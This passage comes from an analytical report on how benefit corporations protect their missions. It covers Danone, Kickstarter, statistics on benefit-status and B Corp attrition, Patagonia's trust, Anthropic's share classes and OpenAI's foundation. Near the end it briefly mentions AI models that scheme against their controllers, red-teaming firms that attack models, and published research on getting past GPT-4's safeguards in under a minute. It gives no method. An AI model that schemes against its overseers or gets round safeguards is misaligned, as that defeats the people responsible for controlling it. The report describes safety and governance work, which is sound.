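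A year after the deal, White said in Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that Inflection was an independent company and still a PBC. White said it would not compete to build the largest computing systems, and called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence a distraction. White also said that keeping Pi going was partly "the execution of the public benefit corp", and that the board supported giving it away.

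This is some evidence that a clause can influence a successor who didn't write it. But White also gave business reasons for keeping Pi, which demonstrated the models' conversational skill and taught the company how people use AI at work. The clause probably wouldn't have stopped White from closing Pi either, because software for wealth managers can fairly claim to improve "productivity". Inflection could drop its free chatbot and still be doing what its charter describes.

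### Danone: the board replaced the chief executive

Investors in Danone, the French food company, removed the main advocate of its mission but left its legal commitment in place. In June 2020 more than 99% of the votes cast at its annual meeting favored making it a *société à mission*, or mission company. French law created this status in 2019. A mission company writes a purpose and a set of social and environmental goals into its articles, a committee monitors its progress, and an independent body checks the results.

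Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chairman and chief executive, was not a founder but had championed the change much as a founder might. Two investment funds, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, soon began pressing for new leadership because the company's returns had fallen behind those of rivals such as Nestlé. The board removed Faber in March 2021, nine months after the vote. Antoine de Saint-Affrique took over as chief executive that September, and Danone kept its mission status.

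Investors who wanted higher returns could seek a new chief executive without challenging the company's legal status. Changing a French company's articles takes two-thirds of the votes at a shareholder meeting, but the board can replace a chief executive by itself. Etsy's investors also got a new chief executive in 2017, who made the cost cuts they wanted.

Danone did not necessarily abandon its mission when it removed Faber. The funds did not campaign to end the company's mission status, and Faber himself had announced plans to cut up to 2,000 jobs a few months earlier, so employees had already faced cost-cutting under him despite that status. The case is good evidence that a legal commitment can outlast its sponsor, but much weaker evidence about how much the commitment changes what the next chief executive does.

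### Kickstarter: an ordinary succession

Kickstarter, a website where people raise money for creative projects, became a Delaware PBC in 2015 while its founders ran it. Co-founder Perry Chen stepped down as chief executive in 2019. Aziz Hasan, who had led design and product, replaced him, and Everette Taylor joined from outside the company to replace Hasan in 2022. Neither successor was a founder, and the company kept the name Kickstarter, PBC under both.

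This was a fairly gentle test of the clause. Chen stayed on as chairman at first, so the company didn't lose its founder's influence all at once. The founders had also said for years that they didn't plan to sell the company or list its shares, which would have put off investors who needed a quick exit. No buyer or activist fund was pushing for a change that the clause might have obstructed.

Kickstarter's charter also gives a new chief executive more specific guidance than Inflection's does. It commits the company to giving 5% of its after-tax profit to arts education and to groups that fight inequality, and to never selling its users' data. A successor with no particular interest in the arts can still calculate the 5%, and a stockholder can check whether the company paid it.

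## How often benefit status is dropped

No one appears to have published the share of benefit corporations that drop their legal status, in Delaware or any other state. Researchers have instead measured how many benefit corporations stay in business and how many companies lose B Corp certification. Kickstarter kept its public benefit clause through two changes of chief executive, while xAI gave up its benefit corporation status after about a year, but two cases can't show which outcome is more common.

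### Why dropped status is hard to count

A company can end its benefit status with a very short filing. In New York, according to the statute on FindLaw, the amendment only has to delete the statement that the company is a benefit corporation. Private companies have little reason to announce the change. A year after xAI dropped its benefit status, even Elon Musk's lawyer seemed unaware of it.

State registers also contain mistakes. NH Business Review's *B Corp's paperwork puzzle* reports that New Hampshire had 55 registered benefit corporations in January 2017, including pizza shops and companies set up to buy Dunkin' Donuts franchises. At least five had registered by accident. The state used the same form for ordinary and benefit corporations, and filers had to select whether the company "is" or "is not" a benefit corporation. One lumberyard's owner learned from the reporter that the business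 was a benefit corporation.

Another of the five, the game developer Tabletop Tycoon, noticed the error by the time its first annual report was due and switched back in March 2016. In a count of dropped status, it would look like a company that quickly abandoned its mission, though it never meant to become a benefit corporation. B Lab's list of about 4,700 benefit corporations had recently included both companies, and Holly Ensign Barstow of B Lab suspected that other states had the same problem. If about one in eleven benefit corporations in those states were also registered by mistake, corrections could easily outnumber deliberate departures.

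A Minnesota company can lose the status without deciding to. According to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Information*, the state revokes it if the company hasn't filed its annual benefit report by March 31. Filing by mail costs $35 and regaining the status costs $540, so a small company that misses the deadline may not bother to regain it. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), a company that loses the status must also change its name, or its legal existence expires after 30 days. A business that is still trading could then appear closed in the register.

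When a benefit corporation fails, its benefit clause disappears even though nobody voted to remove it. A study that counts failures as dropped commitments will therefore exaggerate how often owners abandon a mission, but leaving them out will limit the study to companies that did well enough to last.

Press coverage can't make up for the missing data on how often companies drop benefit status. Reporters wrote about Ben & Jerry's and Allbirds because something had gone wrong, while a benefit corporation that sells itself to a competitor and keeps its benefit clause gets little attention. But reporters also miss companies that delete the clause quietly, so we can't tell whether the problem is more or less common than the known cases suggest.

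### How the denominator changes the rate

Even a perfect count of companies that dropped benefit status would have to be divided by the size of some larger group to give a rate. Suppose that founders in one state form 1,000 benefit corporations. Ten years later, 700 have closed, 250 still belong to their founders, and 50 have been sold or have listed their shares. Twenty of those 50 have dropped their benefit status, and no other company has. Newspapers covered ten of the sales and listings, including eight in which the company dropped the status.

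| Companies counted | Dropped the status | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All companies formed | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Companies still in business | 20 of 300 | 7% |
| Companies sold or listed | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Sales and listings in the news | 8 of 10 | 80% |

The first rate is low mainly because 950 of the companies never faced a sale or a listing. B Lab could truthfully say that 98% of the companies formed never dropped the status, even though 40% of those that got new owners did. The 40% rate is more relevant to a founder who expects to sell.

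Even that figure wouldn't show that sales cause companies to drop the status. Founders who have lost interest in a mission may be more willing to sell, and some of them might have dropped the status even without a sale.

### Whether benefit corporations stay in business

*Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026) tested whether new benefit corporations fail more often than other startups. It compared companies from California's list of those that started as benefit corporations in 2012 and 2013, the first two years the state offered the form, with ordinary corporations from the same years. Staples had selected the ordinary corporations for an earlier study by generating random company numbers. That study recorded each company's status in the state register in 2016, and Staples and Sharma checked again in 2025. They counted a company as surviving if the register listed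 it as active.

| | Benefit corporations | Ordinary corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Active in 2016 | 55 of 106 (51.9%) | 86 of 140 (61.4%) |
| Active in 2025 | 18 of 99 (18.2%) | 34 of 138 (24.6%) |
| Median life of those no longer active | 987 days | 1,031 days |

Benefit corporations had a lower survival rate than ordinary companies at both dates, but neither difference is statistically significant. For 2025, the 95% confidence interval runs from a rate 16.9 percentage points higher for ordinary companies to one 4 points higher for benefit corporations.

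Staples and Sharma conclude that a social mission does not materially affect a startup's survival. Their sample is too small to support such a firm conclusion, because the results are also compatible with benefit corporations being less than half as likely to survive. It is safer to say only that the study found no clear difference.

"Active" status is also an imperfect measure, because California can suspend a company that is still trading if it has unpaid taxes. Staples and Sharma checked how often inactive companies recovered and found that only two of the 105 inactive in 2016 were active in 2025.

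The study measures whether companies survived, not whether they kept their benefit status. If a California company deleted its benefit purpose in 2018 and kept trading, the register would still list it as active and the study would count it as a survivor. Some of the 18 active companies may therefore no longer be benefit corporations.

Staples and Sharma also left out companies that had merged or converted into another form, because these had not necessarily failed. That makes sense in a study of business failure, but it removes the companies most likely to have lost their benefit status in a deal. They also excluded companies that became inactive on the day they were formed. In total, the exclusions removed seven of the 106 benefit corporations and two of the 140 ordinary ones.

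Going out of business is probably a much greater danger to a startup's mission than a vote to remove the benefit purpose from its charter. Even if all 18 active companies had removed it, the 81 inactive ones would outnumber them by more than four to one. The balance may be different for established companies, since those that converted to benefit corporation status after years in business survived at much higher rates than either group of startups.

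### How many companies leave B Corp certification

Departures from B Corp certification are easier to count, because B Lab's public database covers both current and former B Corps. *Certified corporate social responsibility?* (Kim, 2021) found an attrition rate of 23.7% among 4,061 companies over the whole period from 2007 to early 2020. *An Exploratory Analysis of B-Corp Decertification Patterns* (Peprah and Baker, 2025) found that 1,026 of about 4,190 companies, or roughly 25%, were no longer certified. Both studies used B Lab's database, so their similar results are not independent confirmation of each other.

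Neither figure is a yearly rate, and B Lab does not appear to publish one. A 23.7% loss works out to about 5% a year if the companies had joined five years earlier on average, or about 9% a year if they had joined three years earlier. Modern Retail (2025) called dropping the certification "still rare", which is hard to reconcile with a loss of about one company in four unless the description referred only to well-known brands.

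The pooled figures probably understate how many companies eventually leave, because many had joined too recently to have reached their first renewal. The number of certified companies more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, to nearly 8,000, so the same calculation today could give a lower figure even if companies were leaving just as fast.

A better method is to follow companies that joined at the same time. Peprah and Baker, citing Kim's study, report that nearly 70% of the original B Corps were still certified after four or five cycles. Of the companies that left, about 65% did so after one cycle and 90% by the end of the second.

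Differences in joining dates may also explain part of the gap between regions. About 30% of North American companies had left, compared with 14% in Europe and Central Asia. Peprah and Baker suggest that culture or market conditions may be responsible, but note that certification began in Europe only in 2012, so European companies had fewer chances to leave.

Kim found that most of the companies that left had fewer than ten employees. This is only weak evidence that small companies leave more often, because about 54% of all the companies in Peprah and Baker's data were that small. Large companies seem to have stayed, since none of the 48 with 1,000 or more employees had left.

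### Why companies leave

The database doesn't record why a company left. A company that failed its renewal looks the same as one that chose not to renew, and either could have left because of a sale or closure. No published source appears to break down departures by reason (cost, failed renewal, sale or closure).

Peprah and Baker used the number of times a company had certified to try to infer why it left. They argue that companies learn how to pass, so those that leave after three or more certifications probably choose to, while those that leave earlier may be unable to reach the 80 points then required. Their statistical method assumes that a company's score affects its departure only through the number of times it certifies. That assumption is doubtful, because a company that barely passed once is presumably more likely to fail the next time.

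Studies disagree on whether companies that stay certified score higher than those that leave. Kim found higher overall scores among companies that were still certified, whereas Peprah and Baker found no significant difference in the United States and higher scores among the departed companies elsewhere. B Lab's data leave out failing scores, so a departed company's last recorded score comes from an assessment it passed.

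Cost probably leads some small companies to drop certification. Fees range from $1,000 to $50,000 depending on company size, and the process can take up to eight months. *Are you truly sustainable?*, a summary of research at Birkbeck, University of London, cites an earlier finding that companies that lost their certification had lower average sales than those that kept it. Those companies may have left to save money, or they may have been failing anyway.

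Other companies give up B Corp certification because they think the standards are too weak. Dr. Bronner's said that staying certified "now contradicts our mission". FoodPrint's *Dr. Bronner's dumped its B Corp certification. Was it the right move?* reports that Daisy Scholte of the Dutch travel company Better Places said it had left a year earlier for similar reasons. The British pet food company Scrumbles gave up its certification in 2025 and told the BBC that B Lab seemed more interested in growing its membership.

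These companies should not be counted as having lost their missions, because even those that leave to save money may carry on as before. Peprah and Baker cite a study of organic farming in which small producers kept their organic practices after giving up a costly certificate.

Past departure rates may also be a poor guide to the next few years, because existing B Corps must now renew under B Lab's stricter standards. The new standards require companies to improve over time, which the old ones only expected. Britain has more than 3,000 B Corps, and Sillitoe (2026) reported in September in *New chapter for B Corp* that the first 20 British companies had certified under the new rules. Departures could rise as the other companies reach their renewal dates.

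None of these figures measure how often companies drop their legal status, because the certificate and the charter are separate. But a company that changed its charter only to get certified has less reason to keep the clause afterwards.

### Which rates exist

| Rate | Companies and years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New benefit corporations still in business | California, formed 2012–13, checked in 2025 | 18% |
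| B Corps no longer certified | Worldwide, 2007 to 2020 | 24–25% |
| B Corps leaving each year | Any | No published figure |
| Listed PBCs that ended their status | The 19 listed by the end of 2023 | At least one, Allbirds; most others unconfirmed |
| Benefit corporations that dropped their legal status | Any state | No published figure |
| Benefit corporations that dropped it after a sale or a founder's exit | Any state | No published figure |

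Delaware's records could probably supply the main missing figure, which is how often companies drop benefit status. A company must file with the state to give up the status, and Chen and Mezzanotti have already used the state's records to identify 943 companies that switched into it.

A researcher without access to those records could draw a random sample of companies from old lists of PBCs and order their current charters. The lists must be old because a current list omits every company that has dropped the status. If 2% of PBCs had dropped it, a sample of 300 would include only about six of them. To learn what happens after a sale, the researcher would need a separate sample of PBCs that had been sold.

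## Trusts, special shares and other added protections

Founders can make the public benefit clause harder for a later owner to drop, though no one can say how likely an owner is to drop it. They can require a larger vote to remove it, attach a veto to one share, let a trust or nonprofit elect directors, or give a trust all the votes. Each arrangement lets someone refuse what investors want, so its value depends largely on who holds that power and who can replace them.

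### Supermajority provisions that protect themselves

A supermajority provision gives a veto to any stockholders who together hold enough votes. Under Delaware's default rule for voting requirements in a charter, repealing the provision takes the same supermajority.

The veto belongs to whoever owns the shares at the time, so it gives no protection once a buyer owns the whole company. It also did not protect Allbirds' conservation clause, because most holders of the high-vote shares wanted the clause removed.

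A higher threshold can let a small shareholder block a change to the benefit clause. Suppose Larkwell, the hypothetical maker of well-water test kits, requires 90% of all votes to change its public benefit clause, and its directors want the clause to cover city districts with lead pipes as well as rural wells. An investor who holds 11% of the votes and cares about neither could block the change until the company bought back the investor's shares at a good price.

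### A special share with a veto

A company can also attach the veto to a single share. Larkwell's founders could create a class of one share, with no dividends and no ordinary votes, and give that share to a rural water charity. The charter would require the charity's written consent before the company could amend the public benefit clause, merge, move to another state, dissolve or sell its main assets. Governments kept "golden shares" of this kind when they privatized companies in the 1980s, to stop unwelcome takeovers.

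New investment doesn't dilute the charity's veto. A buyer who acquires every other share still needs the charity's consent, whereas a supermajority provision would no longer restrain that buyer.

The charity can give up the veto by consenting to a change or, unless the charter forbids it, by selling the share. A charity that is short of money might be willing to do either in return for a large donation from the swimming-pool company. The founders could reduce that risk by choosing a charity with other income and by letting the share pass only to a similar charity.

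The veto also covers only the listed decisions. The charity could stop Larkwell from removing rural drinking water from its charter, but it couldn't make the company sell rural kits, keep its engineers or fire a chief executive who favored the swimming pool market.

### A trust or nonprofit that elects directors

A company can give a trust or nonprofit a special class of stock that elects some or all of the directors. This gives the holder influence over how the company is run, because the board chooses the chief executive and approves the budget. If those directors form a majority, they can block anything that needs the board's approval, including a merger or a charter amendment.

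The trustees can't simply give the directors orders, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. Trustees who dislike a decision usually have to persuade the directors or replace them.

Investors can try to undo the arrangement by changing the trust's terms, converting its special stock into ordinary shares, or influencing who becomes a trustee. Founders therefore need to protect the trust agreement as well as the charter. Ben & Jerry's independent directors chose their own successors for 25 years, until a new owner changed the rules on who could serve.

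### Patagonia: a purpose trust with all the votes

Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave the outdoor clothing company away in September 2022. They transferred all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which has no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. Patagonia remained a benefit corporation.

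A purpose trust holds property for a stated purpose, such as running a company according to certain values, rather than for particular people. It has no beneficiary who could sue the trustees, so its creator normally names someone to enforce it. Some states limit these trusts to 21 years, while others, including Delaware, let them last indefinitely.

Patagonia's trustees elect the whole board and cast every vote on a sale or a charter amendment, so investors cannot outvote them. The founder's heirs cannot sell the voting shares. The weak point is the trustees, who at first were family members and close advisers. If later trustees wanted to sell the company, the outcome would depend on the trust's terms and on whether anyone was willing to enforce them.

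Patagonia's structure is only four years old and probably hasn't been tested much, because the company is profitable and its founding family is committed. It is also expensive for the owners, since the Chouinards gave up a company worth about $3 billion. Fried and Reiter point out that Patagonia, like the engineering company Bosch and the browser maker Mozilla, is controlled by a mission-driven body but has no outside investors. A startup that needs $50 million can't copy Patagonia exactly. It could keep all the votes in a trust and sell nonvoting shares, but investors would probably pay less for those shares.

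### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised its money from investors and combines a trust with several special shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company has five classes of common stock.

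| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no general votes | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
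| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's trust has one Class T share and chooses four of the company's seven directors. It has seats for five trustees, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). Four seats were filled at the time of the filing. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

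The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this group of trustees looks suited to good corporate governance but not to AI safety in particular (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they act mainly through the directors they choose.

Most founders lose their majority after a few funding rounds, but the single Class F share gives Anthropic's co-founders 50.1% of the general votes however many new shares the company sells. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. At that ratio, the seven co-founders together own roughly 10%. Each has promised to give away 80% of their holding, which would leave the seven with about 2% of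 the company and the same 50.1% of the votes.

If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as Class A's. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three co-founders in it for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust should gain influence as the founders leave. After Class F lapses, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, a common defense against hostile takeovers (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report).

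These arrangements make Anthropic's public benefit clause much harder for investors to remove than an ordinary PBC's. The trust's directors could refuse to propose removing it, and the co-founders could vote the proposal down. They could block a takeover by merger in the same two ways. Someone who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the votes.

The co-founders could not drop the clause alone, but they and the trust could still drop it together, unless employees have a say through their Class E shares. At xAI, by contrast, no separate body seems to have had the power to block Musk from ending the company's benefit corporation status.

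### Can investors still end Anthropic's trust?

Investors could once change the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, at least on paper. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to change the terms. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, as "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority would grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

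That last route led to doubts about whether the trust had any real power, since a trust that a few large investors could rewrite would offer little protection against them. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to this route and to a term that let groups of long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement.

The only published figure for the size of the supermajority comes from a weak source, an AI-generated fact check on the Longterm Wiki. According to the fact check, the threshold before November 2025 was 75% of certain voting shares, though stockholders could instead act through majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter still described a supermajority of investors as able to dismiss the trustees, but noted that the full details of this power were not public.

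The charter in force just before the listing didn't contain that power. The LessWrong post found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. The post presumed that any power to dissolve the trust was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Four days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), also reported that the trust's rules were undisclosed.

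The registration statement's cover says that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the company's directors, and it mentions no power for investors to end the trust. Mowshowitz, who read the filing in detail, concludes that the co-founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) finds that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties.

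The power to overrule the trust seems to have passed at least partly from investors to the co-founders and employees. It is unclear whether investors can still overrule the trust on their own and, if so, what vote they would need.

Whether outside investors could remove the trustees without the co-founders depends on whether the supermajority includes Class F votes. If it does, they couldn't, because they have less than half of the total votes. The co-founders have 50.1%, so with their support a two-thirds vote would need only about a third of the Class A votes, and a 75% vote about half. If the supermajority leaves out Class F votes, a large enough group of investors might still remove the trustees against the founders' wishes.

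Employees and co-founders have a financial stake too. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, each co-founder's shares were worth about $21 billion, and the fifth that each plans to keep would be worth more than $4 billion. They may care deeply about the mission, but they are not disinterested in the way the trustees are meant to be. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

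The filing also covers the case where the Class T share ends up with someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. They would be in much the same position as the directors of any other PBC.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI also has a separate body that controls its board, but it is a charity, so state officials have a role. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later raised money through a commercial subsidiary. In 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in October 2025 the business became a PBC controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

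The foundation owns only 26% of the company, but it alone appoints the directors and it can remove them. Investors who own most of the shares therefore can't replace the board as they could at an ordinary PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the other commitments that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured before agreeing not to oppose the change:

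- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair attends the PBC's board meetings but is not one of its directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must have no seat on the PBC's board.
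- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The first commitment goes well beyond Delaware's balancing requirement, under which directors must consider the mission but can give it little weight. Its effect will depend largely on what counts as a safety issue. Whether to release a model that is good at hacking is clearly a safety issue, and the price of a subscription clearly isn't. But testing a model for three weeks instead of six to launch before a rival involves both safety and money, and OpenAI's directors would have to decide which rule applied.

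The committee comes in late in the process. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group first assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but only if its members learn enough in time. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has a right to the information the PBC's directors regularly receive and to any other safety information they get.

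Most members of the foundation's board also sit on the PBC's board, so they are often supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's 26% stake gives it a similar interest in the company's value. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline for having two directors who don't sit on the PBC's board. He observes the PBC's board without a vote.

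The attorneys general can enforce commitments that OpenAI's stockholders might not want to enforce. A PBC's beneficiaries can't sue, but under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". OpenAI also made its commitments directly to the state. It signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that confirms the foundation's power over directors and the committee's power to halt releases. A PBC that isn't controlled by a charity, such as Anthropic, has no public official with a comparable role.

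Both attorneys general are elected, so enforcement will depend on who holds the office, whether they notice a problem and how much they care about the case. The published Delaware terms give the attorney general advance notice of governance changes but don't mention a right to approve them, so an official who objected might have to negotiate or go to court.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its undisputed legal power to dismiss Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. The 2025 commitments give the foundation's directors clearer powers but don't protect them from that kind of pressure.

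### The case for letting investors remove guardians

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people like Ben & Jerry's independent directors. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs money from investors and cooperation from founders and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, as they say happened at Ben & Jerry's. Nobody can dismiss guardians or tie their pay to results, the latter because a goal such as benefiting humanity has no agreed measure.

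Their other example is OpenAI. They argue that its directors risked wiping out the investors in 2023 and ended up with Altman back in charge. Several of the company's most safety-minded researchers then left to found possible competitors. Fried and Reiter therefore favor the "kill switch" they saw in Anthropic's trust. It let a supermajority of investors dismiss the guardians.

The argument has some force. A guardian who can't be removed may be mistaken, stubborn or bad at the job, and a company that collapses can't pursue its mission. Investors may also put up more money if they know they have a last resort, just as they may accept PBC status more readily when they can vote to leave it.

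There are only two cases, however, and the OpenAI case doesn't fit the theory neatly. Fried and Reiter say that the directors acted at least partly for the sake of the safety mission. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to the dismissal. If the review was right, an ordinary board might have done the same, and the episode shows less about guardians than about how hard it is to dismiss a popular chief executive.

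Fried and Reiter contrast these companies with two older ones, the chocolate maker Hershey, which a trust controls, and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls. Those mission-driven owners have caused no such conflict, and their missions mostly align with investors' interests. Guardians at an AI company, however, might have to refuse a product that would earn billions. Fried and Reiter predict that few firms will choose guardians whom investors can't remove, and they warn regulators not to rely on companies to appoint them voluntarily.

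They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do much good, because rivals without guardians would take whatever business those companies turned down. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing gives this some support. On that reading, Anthropic won't act alone to slow the development of its most advanced models, and considers most such measures worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them.

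### When the mission becomes costly

A kill switch is most likely to fail to protect the mission when the mission is expensive. Fried and Reiter partly concede this, writing that a kill switch reduces guardians' power to achieve their mission and makes them more likely to do too little.

If investors can dismiss an AI company's trustees with 80% of the votes, the trustees could easily lose their power when the most depends on it. Few investors will bother to organize a vote if the directors appointed by the trustees delay a new model for a month and the share price falls by 1% as a result, and many will respect the caution. But if the directors find a serious danger and shelve the model for two years, and the share price halves, fund managers with a duty to their clients would find it hard to vote against removing the trustees.

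Investors may be able to influence the trust without voting. Trustees who expect to lose such a vote could avoid it by choosing directors who are more accommodating to investors, and outsiders would see no sign of a conflict.

A company could design the switch to limit this problem. If a removal took effect only after a year, the trustees could still hold back a dangerous model during that year, and investors could still remove trustees who had lost their judgment. The company could also require proof of misconduct or let a court decide. Any of these conditions would make the switch less useful to investors, some of whom would probably ask for a lower share price in return.

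Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, said that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. A PBC's directors have more freedom, as the MPower ruling has since confirmed. At Anthropic, the co-founders and the trust's directors could each refuse a buyer, so the company is probably better protected against an unwelcome takeover than against any other threat.

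Competition is harder to guard against. Kreps noted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become much more careful about dangerous requests, and asked whether the companies would rethink those safeguards as Chinese models with fewer limits gained ground. Anthropic's directors could loosen the safeguards without a stockholder vote. They could argue that humanity is better off if a fairly careful company stays ahead of a careless one, and this would be hard to disprove because Anthropic's public benefit clause is so broad.

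## What this means for small AI safety companies

Anthropic could afford to design five classes of shares and a trust. The small companies that sell safety tools to Anthropic and its rivals have less money for lawyers and less power to refuse investors. Some evaluate models for dangerous abilities or a tendency to deceive people. Others work on interpretability, explaining a model's behavior from its internal calculations. Red-teaming companies attack models to find weaknesses, and security companies sell software that blocks such attacks.

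### Which of them are PBCs

Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, has called itself a PBC since at least 2024, when it announced its first $7 million in funding and gave its purpose as "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems". Goodfire reports that it later raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), and then another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

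By the time of that last round, Goodfire was putting more effort into training models, as well as understanding them. It had used interpretability to halve how often one language model made things up. Some people who joined to study models might see this as a change of mission, while others might see it as the most useful result the research could have. Goodfire's published purpose is broad enough for both views, but the binding wording appears only in its charter and may be more specific.

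Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, meaning covert work against the people who are supposed to control them. It operated under a nonprofit sponsor until January 2026, when it announced that it was becoming a PBC because a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised a seed round of undisclosed size, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build software that monitors AI agents. It also bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm, so that the charity's assets would not pass to private owners without fair payment.

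Apollo added its own protection by reserving the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board grows that large, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote him. Apollo didn't say in its announcement who can remove a mission director, which matters as much as the director's mandate.

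A smaller company, Luthien, cited Apollo's example when it announced its move from nonprofit to Delaware PBC. It had joined a startup program that accepts only for-profit companies, and it found grants too slow for a market where businesses were quickly adopting AI coding agents. Its charter provides for a director chosen by an outside "Mission Guardian Entity", but the founders have put off the appointment and set no deadline.

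For now Luthien relies on its founders, whose shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority of votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. That is much better protection against dilution than most founders have, though it wouldn't help if the founders lost interest.

Elicit, which makes AI software for reviewing research papers, took the same route in 2023, when it left the nonprofit Ought and became a PBC.

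Gray Swan, a red-teaming and security company, raised $40 million in May 2026. The announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), gives the company's mission as helping the world use AI safely and securely but doesn't mention PBC status. Gray Swan's PBC status is therefore unconfirmed, as is that of Irregular, which also tests the security of AI models.

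The industry is small and closely connected. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, for example, also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, and OpenAI is a Gray Swan customer. A conflict of interest like this needs specific rules, such as a requirement that Kolter take no part in decisions about Gray Swan's contracts, because a public benefit clause doesn't address it.

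### Who has bought them

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, bought the AI security company Robust Intelligence in October 2024. Cisco was already an investor, according to Fenwick, the law firm that represented it. Robust Intelligence had developed automated attacks on AI models and a "firewall" to block them. Cisco describes the company as the core of its AI Defense security product and its Foundation AI research group. The work has continued inside the much larger company, which still promotes research showing how to break through GPT-4's safeguards in less than a minute. Cisco can publish such results more comfortably than OpenAI, which makes GPT-4.

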